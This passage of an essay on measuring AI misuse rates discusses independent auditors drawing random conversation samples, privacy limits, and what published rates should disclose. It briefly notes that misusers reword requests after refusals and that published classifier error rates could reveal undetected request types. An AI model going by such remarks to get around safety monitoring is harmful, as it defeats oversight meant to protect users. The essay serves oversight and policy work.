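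The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. People trying to misuse a model change their wording when it refuses, which can raise the risk well above the line. The forecast covers only what the model would do if someone asked, so a developer also needs a sample of conversations, which shows what people ask, to estimate how often dangerous answers will reach real users.

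### Who should draw the sample

So far, AI providers have drawn most of the samples themselves. They have the data and understand it best, but they have an interest in a low rate of harmful use. They choose the period, the definition of harm and whether to publish.

A government could demand the records and draw its own sample. It would have no commercial reason to want a low misuse rate. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and many would object to officials having access to those conversations, even for statistics. The government might also be tempted to use them for something other than measuring misuse.

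An independent auditor seems the best compromise. The provider would first fix a list of all conversation numbers for the month, and the auditor would draw a random sample from it, so that the provider could not select the harmless ones. The classifiers could run on the provider's own computers, where the auditor would check the results. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor could open ordinary accounts under other names, have conversations that include known violations, and see whether these appear. The same test conversations would help measure sensitivity. As in the Gujarat pollution experiment, paying the auditor from a central fund would be better than letting the provider choose and pay one.

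Users can also donate their conversations to researchers without involving the provider. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same main title as the OpenAI study, collected donated conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It used OpenAI's published categories so that its results would be directly comparable with the company's. Donations are a good way to check a company's account of ordinary use, but they are nearly useless for measuring crime because few scammers will volunteer their transcripts.

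Privacy is the hardest constraint on all of these arrangements. Looking for two harmful conversations among 259,000 unflagged ones means reading many innocent people's private messages. Researchers have mostly avoided this. In OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), for example, classifiers processed all the conversations of a group of heavy users and a random sample from a control group, without human review. This protects the users, but nobody checks the classifiers against the conversations they measure. Sharma and colleagues viewed no user data without permission, which is probably why they tested their classifiers on conversations that users had submitted as feedback.

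A provider could ask a random sample of users for permission to have someone read one of their conversations. People with something to hide would refuse more often, which is the same problem that refused visits create for end-use checks.

Removing names does not solve the privacy problem. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) describes attempts to have a language model predict users' demographic characteristics from their ChatGPT conversations, which is a reason not to give outsiders even anonymized records. Summaries carry some risk as well. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the groups Clio produced, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are difficult for its detailed descriptions, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents a way to extract private information from such summaries. Auditors could publish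 a misuse rate without releasing any summaries, because the rate needs only a count, which reveals much less than a written description.

### What a published rate should state

Readers can interpret a misuse rate only if they know which use it covers, how the provider selected the conversations, how often the classification is wrong, and how much use is missing. The figures discussed above vary widely in how much of this they provide:

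| Source | Population | Selection | Known errors | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude free and Pro plans | Random, 1 million | 94% accuracy on artificial topics | Business, software and zero-retention customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in a week, and messages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude consumer use, one week | Random, 1.5 million | Screening misses about 12%; false positives not measured | Users with malicious intent |
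| Anthropic | Not stated | Accounts its detection systems found | Appeals only | Not stated |

A better statement might read as follows, with invented numbers. "In March, the model fulfilled a request for help with fraud in between 8 and 17 of every million conversations on consumer plans. An auditor drew a million conversations at random, and reviewers read every flagged one and 259,000 others. The estimate does not cover business customers, who account for 40 percent of all conversations, or anyone using downloaded models." A reader could compare these three sentences with next year's figure.

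The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires Anthropic to use common templates to report how it moderates content for some features of Claude (Anthropic, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, 2026). A similar template for misuse rates would make it harder for a company to quietly change its definition of misuse between reports.

Companies may object that honest measurement would make them look bad, because a provider that searches carefully will find more misuse than one that hardly looks, and newspapers will compare the two numbers. This problem is the main reason to publish error rates along with the estimate. If one provider reports 2 harmful conversations per million using a classifier that misses 90 percent of them, and another reports 10 per million using a classifier that misses 20 percent, the true rates are 20 and 12.5 per million, so the first provider has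 the higher rate of misuse.

Publishing those error rates could help misusers learn which kinds of request most often go unnoticed. A provider could give the detailed figures to the auditor and publish only a broad range, or delay publication until it has fixed the worst gaps. A scammer would learn very little from the overall rate that they couldn't learn by trying the service.

A more fundamental objection is that averages are irrelevant to the worst kinds of misuse. One person who succeeds in making a biological weapon could do more harm than a million petty frauds without visibly changing the misuse rate. Reviewers can address such cases better by following leads and testing safeguards than by reading random conversations. Random samples are more useful for common kinds of misuse, such as scams and spam, where a government deciding on new rules needs to know whether they occur in one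 conversation in a thousand or one in a million.
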